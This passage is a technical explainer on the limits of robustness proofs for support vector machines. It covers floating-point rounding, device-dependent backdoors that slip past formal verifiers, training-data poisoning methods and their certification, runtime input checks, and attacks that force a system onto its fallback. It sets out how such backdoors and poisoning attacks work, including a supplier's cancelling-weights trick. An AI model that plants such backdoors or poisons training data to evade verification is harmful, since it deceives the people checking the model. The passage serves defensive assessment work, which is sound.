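SAVer already rounds outwards. Ranzato and Zanella use the standard C function fesetround to switch the processor between rounding down and rounding up, which is faster than using a special arithmetic library. Their printed rule for adding two intervals pairs the wrong ends, so [3, 5] + [1, 2] would give [8, 3]. This is probably a misprint, but a few small sums would show whether the program adds intervals correctly. The compiler settings also need checking, because some compilers rearrange arithmetic without regard to the rounding direction. The C standard also doesn't require the exponential function, which the RBF kernel needs, to round in the chosen direction.

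Outward rounding produces a range that contains the score exact arithmetic would give. The device computes a rounded score, which depends on the order of addition and can fall outside that range. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like this to hide backdoors from verifiers. They took a neural network that classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly and added a small sum whose result depended on the device. When the sum came out differently, the network switched to wrong answers and its accuracy fell to 0.11%. One version worked on a graphics card that processed ten images at a time but failed when the same card processed them one at a time.

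They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed a backdoor that switched on when the device used a different precision from the verifier. Of three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all eight verifiers caught the easiest and missed the hardest. The precision backdoor did switch on, but the hardest addition-order backdoor never did in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so it shows a gap in the guarantee but not a resulting malfunction.

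In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) had earlier fooled a single verifier in a similar way. They pointed out that whoever submits a network for verification may also control how it runs afterwards.

Neither team tested SVMs, but the mathematical results of Szász and colleagues concern plain sums, and an SVM's score is a sum. A dishonest supplier could add two support vectors at the same point whose contributions are 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, which cancel in exact arithmetic. If the program adds the other support vectors' contributions between these two, every contribution between −0.5 and 0.5 is lost to rounding. If all of them are that small, the score equals b. Ordinary training limits every weight to C, so weights this large would be easy to spot.

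For an honestly trained SVM, a standard bound from numerical analysis limits the rounding error in the sum. Adding n numbers in any order produces an error of at most about n × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit arithmetic and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit. With 10,000 support vectors and S = 5,000, the bound is about 0.000000006 in 64-bit arithmetic and 3 in 32-bit, though typical errors are far smaller. An assessor can add an allowance for rounding in the kernel values to this bound and require the verifier's lower bound to exceed the total instead of zero. This makes almost no difference in 64-bit arithmetic but could rule out most proofs in 32-bit.

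There are two other ways to close the gap. The first works if the device always adds in the same order. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic encloses the device's result if it follows that order with the same precision and rounding. The second is to avoid floating-point numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends this for neural networks, by storing their numbers in a coarser form. An SVM that uses whole numbers gets the same total in any order, provided the total never overflows, but the verifier then has to analyse the whole-number version.

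### Scaling, feature extraction and retraining

A proof starts with the numbers that enter the SVM, so it doesn't cover errors in preparing them. In the patient alarm described earlier, the software rescales blood oxygen from 70–100% to a range of 0 to 1. If an update changes the original range to 60–100% and nobody retrains the SVM, a reading of 90% becomes 0.75 instead of 0.67. Since oxygen has a weight of −6, the patient's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 without any attacker. The old proofs are still true of the rescaled numbers, but those numbers now correspond to different oxygen readings.

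Preprocessing can also enlarge an attacker's changes. A common sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours. If every original pixel can change by up to δ, a sharpened pixel can change by up to 9δ. A proof with δ = 0.03 for the sharpened image therefore covers changes of only 0.0033 to the original, which is less than one grey level. Averaging neighbouring pixels doesn't enlarge the changes, because an average can't change by more than the largest change among its pixels. An assessor can either carry P(x) through the preprocessing in this way or run the verifier on the preprocessing and the SVM together.

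Sensors can fail in ways that no small perturbation set covers. A probe that slips off a finger may keep reporting its last value, while the patient's true oxygen level can be far outside any small set centred on that value.

Retraining produces a different SVM, so the old proofs don't automatically carry over, though some can for a linear SVM with features between 0 and 1. If retraining changes the weights by Δw and the offset by Δb, no score changes by more than ‖Δw‖₁ + |Δb|. For example, if each of 784 weights changes by 0.001 and the offset changes by 0.01, the limit is 0.794, and every input whose old lower bound was above 0.794 is still stable. For a kernel SVM, running the verifier again is simpler. Engineers often recalculate the scaling when they retrain, so they should record the versions of the SVM, the scaling and the feature-extraction code with each proof.

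### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can cause errors that a robustness proof doesn't rule out. If this poisoning moves the decision boundary, the verifier will correctly prove that the poisoned SVM is stable at many inputs, including some that the SVM now misclassifies. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who alters the training data so that the resulting model approves the loan. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists data poisoning alongside adversarial examples.

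*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how much damage a single training example could do. The attack copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. It then calculates which small change to the copy would most increase the SVM's loss on a separate validation set, makes that change, and updates the SVM, repeating these steps until the loss stops rising. The attacker only needs to add one example, without altering the existing data, and anyone can do that by submitting a file to a public malware collection used for training.

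They tested linear SVMs on three pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images per test. In the runs they chose to show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling a copied image without altering it did much less harm. These results are close to a worst case, because the attacker knew all the training data and one image in a hundred is a larger share than one attacker could usually supply. In 2012 nobody could prove how much damage such an attack could do.

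Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, can calculate the worst damage an attacker can do by changing the training data, though exactly only for very small problems. They write the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no worse one exists. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid limit on the damage.

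In tests on linear SVMs with 100 training points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker could change at most five labels. The result also assumes that training starts from the same initial weights and uses the data in the same order. The method follows gradient descent step by step, whereas most SVM software solves directly for the best weights, so the certificate does not apply to an SVM trained with such software.

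A much faster method exists for certifying an SVM against attackers who change only labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) proves that if C is small enough, all training examples get equal weight, whatever their labels. The condition is that, for each training example, the absolute kernel values between it and all the training examples add up to at most 1/C. The SVM's prediction is then a vote in which each training example supports its own label, weighted by its kernel value with the new input.

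The fewest label changes that flip a vote are easy to find. Suppose seven training examples contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.2, for a total of 1.6. Changing a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker starts with the largest positive contribution. Changing the label of one 0.5 example lowers the total to 0.6, and changing the other lowers it to −0.4. The attacker needs two changes, so the answer is certified against any single label change.

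On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some correct answers after 1,000 label changes (2% of the training set). An earlier method that splits the data among many models certified none beyond 500 changes.

That result assumes that the attacker can't alter the images, add new ones or tamper with the separate network that turns images into features. It also assumes an SVM without the usual offset b. A small C can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive. A small C also leaves every training example with a non-zero weight, so all 50,000 become support vectors, which makes SAVer slower and probably less precise. An SVM designed for easy proofs against poisoning may therefore be harder to verify against evasion.

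### Verifying each input as it arrives

Proofs for a test set do not cover new inputs, but a device can run the verifier on every input it receives. Let z be the received input and x the clean original, which the device does not have access to. Suppose the verifier proves that the SVM gives the same class to every input within δ of z. If the attacker changed x by at most δ, then x is within δ of z, so the SVM gives x and z the same class and the attack has not changed the classification.

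The same reasoning shows that the check catches every successful attack of this size. If an attacker moves x by at most δ to an input z with a different class, the ball around z contains x, so a sound verifier cannot prove that z is stable.

When an attacker can make changes in only one direction, the verifier must check the opposite direction, starting from the received file. The attacker in the PDF study could add keywords but not remove them, so the original of a received file has the same number of keywords or fewer. The verifier must cover those possible originals. Checking only files with more keywords would miss the original.

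The SVM may still misclassify the clean original. An attacker who can change the input by more than δ may also still succeed, as Ghiasi and colleagues did with attack images that were themselves certified as robust.

The time needed to prove an input robust depends on the kernel. For a two-class linear SVM, it takes only one division once the score is computed. SAVer's half a second per image would be acceptable for an email attachment or a medical scan, but not for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Plain interval analysis takes a few milliseconds but proves fewer inputs robust.

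In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how often such a check would reject inputs. For each input to a neural network, they used a verifier to find the largest distance within which it could prove that the class stays the same. They rejected inputs for which this distance was below 0.01. On MNIST, with 100 inputs of each kind, the rule rejected 3% of correctly classified images and 75% of misclassified ones. It also rejected every adversarial example from two attacks designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

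The perfect score against those two attacks overstates how well the rule detects attacks in general. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the boundary, where the provable distance must be tiny. A cruder attack that shifted pixels by 0.1 went further past the boundary, and 5% of its images were not detected. On a less accurate network for colour photographs, images from this kind of attack had almost the same provable distances as genuine ones. An attacker who knows the rule could aim for a point well inside the wrong class, and then only the guarantee for changes of at most δ would still hold.

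### Forcing the system to give up

When the verifier finds no proof, the system needs a fallback, such as asking a person. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, pointed out that an attacker may want to trigger the fallback, because it usually costs more or works less well than the classifier and may not be able to handle every input at once. They poisoned 1% of a neural network's training data so that a secret pattern in the input would make proofs fail. The share of inputs with a proof fell by up to 95 percentage points.

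An attacker can trigger an SVM's fallback without poisoning anything. To flip the decision of a two-class linear SVM, the attacker has to move every feature by the flipping distance. To prevent a proof, the attacker only has to bring the input within δ of the boundary, so the change needed is smaller by δ. The earlier 784-pixel image had a flipping distance of 0.051, so with δ = 0.03, a change of 0.021 per pixel is enough to trigger the fallback. A larger δ protects against stronger attacks, but it makes the fallback easier to trigger and sends more ordinary inputs to it.

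An assessor should therefore ask what happens if every input goes to the fallback for a day. A mail server can hold suspicious messages until someone reviews them, but a car that brakes whenever an input lacks a proof could cause a collision, and an attacker could make it brake.

### Hazards, redundancy and safety standards

A safety argument starts with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and works back to its possible causes. For the patient alarm, one hazard is that a patient's oxygen falls and no alarm sounds. A proof of stability deals with only one of the causes below.

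| Cause of a missed alarm | Does a stability proof help? | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Readings are slightly wrong, within P(x) | Yes, if the input has a proof | A second measurement |
| The SVM misclassifies accurate readings | No | Tests on new patients, a fixed oxygen limit |
| The probe slips and repeats its last value | No | A check for readings that never change |
| An update changes the scaling | No | Known test inputs after every update |
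| Somebody alters the training labels | No | Control over who can edit them |
| The loudspeaker fails | No | A regular self-test |

The hazard also determines which answers need a proof. If the alarm is sounding, a small error in the readings can't cause a missed alarm. The device could therefore run the verifier only when the SVM doesn't raise an alarm, and ask a nurse for a second reading if the verifier finds no proof. False alarms are a separate hazard and need their own limit.

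A backup helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the SVM. If an SVM and an alarm set at a fixed oxygen limit each miss 1% of emergencies independently, about one emergency in 10,000 is missed by both. But if they share a probe, both fail when it slips. A second SVM trained on similar data is a poor backup against an attacker, because adversarial examples that work on one often work on the other.

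Few standards deal with this kind of proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness, but it covers only neural networks. Much of its approach would also work for SVMs, and SDVer rewrites an SVM as a neural network, but a regulator need not accept the result as compliance with the standard.

The second edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, covers supervised learning, which includes SVM training. It distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware and calls for developers to verify both. The agency began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025, so an applicant should check which text now applies. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the main standard for airborne software, isn't limited to any type of classifier. It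 requires developers to justify that their method never declares a property true when it may be false. A proof that ignores how the device rounds and adds numbers would be hard to defend under that rule.
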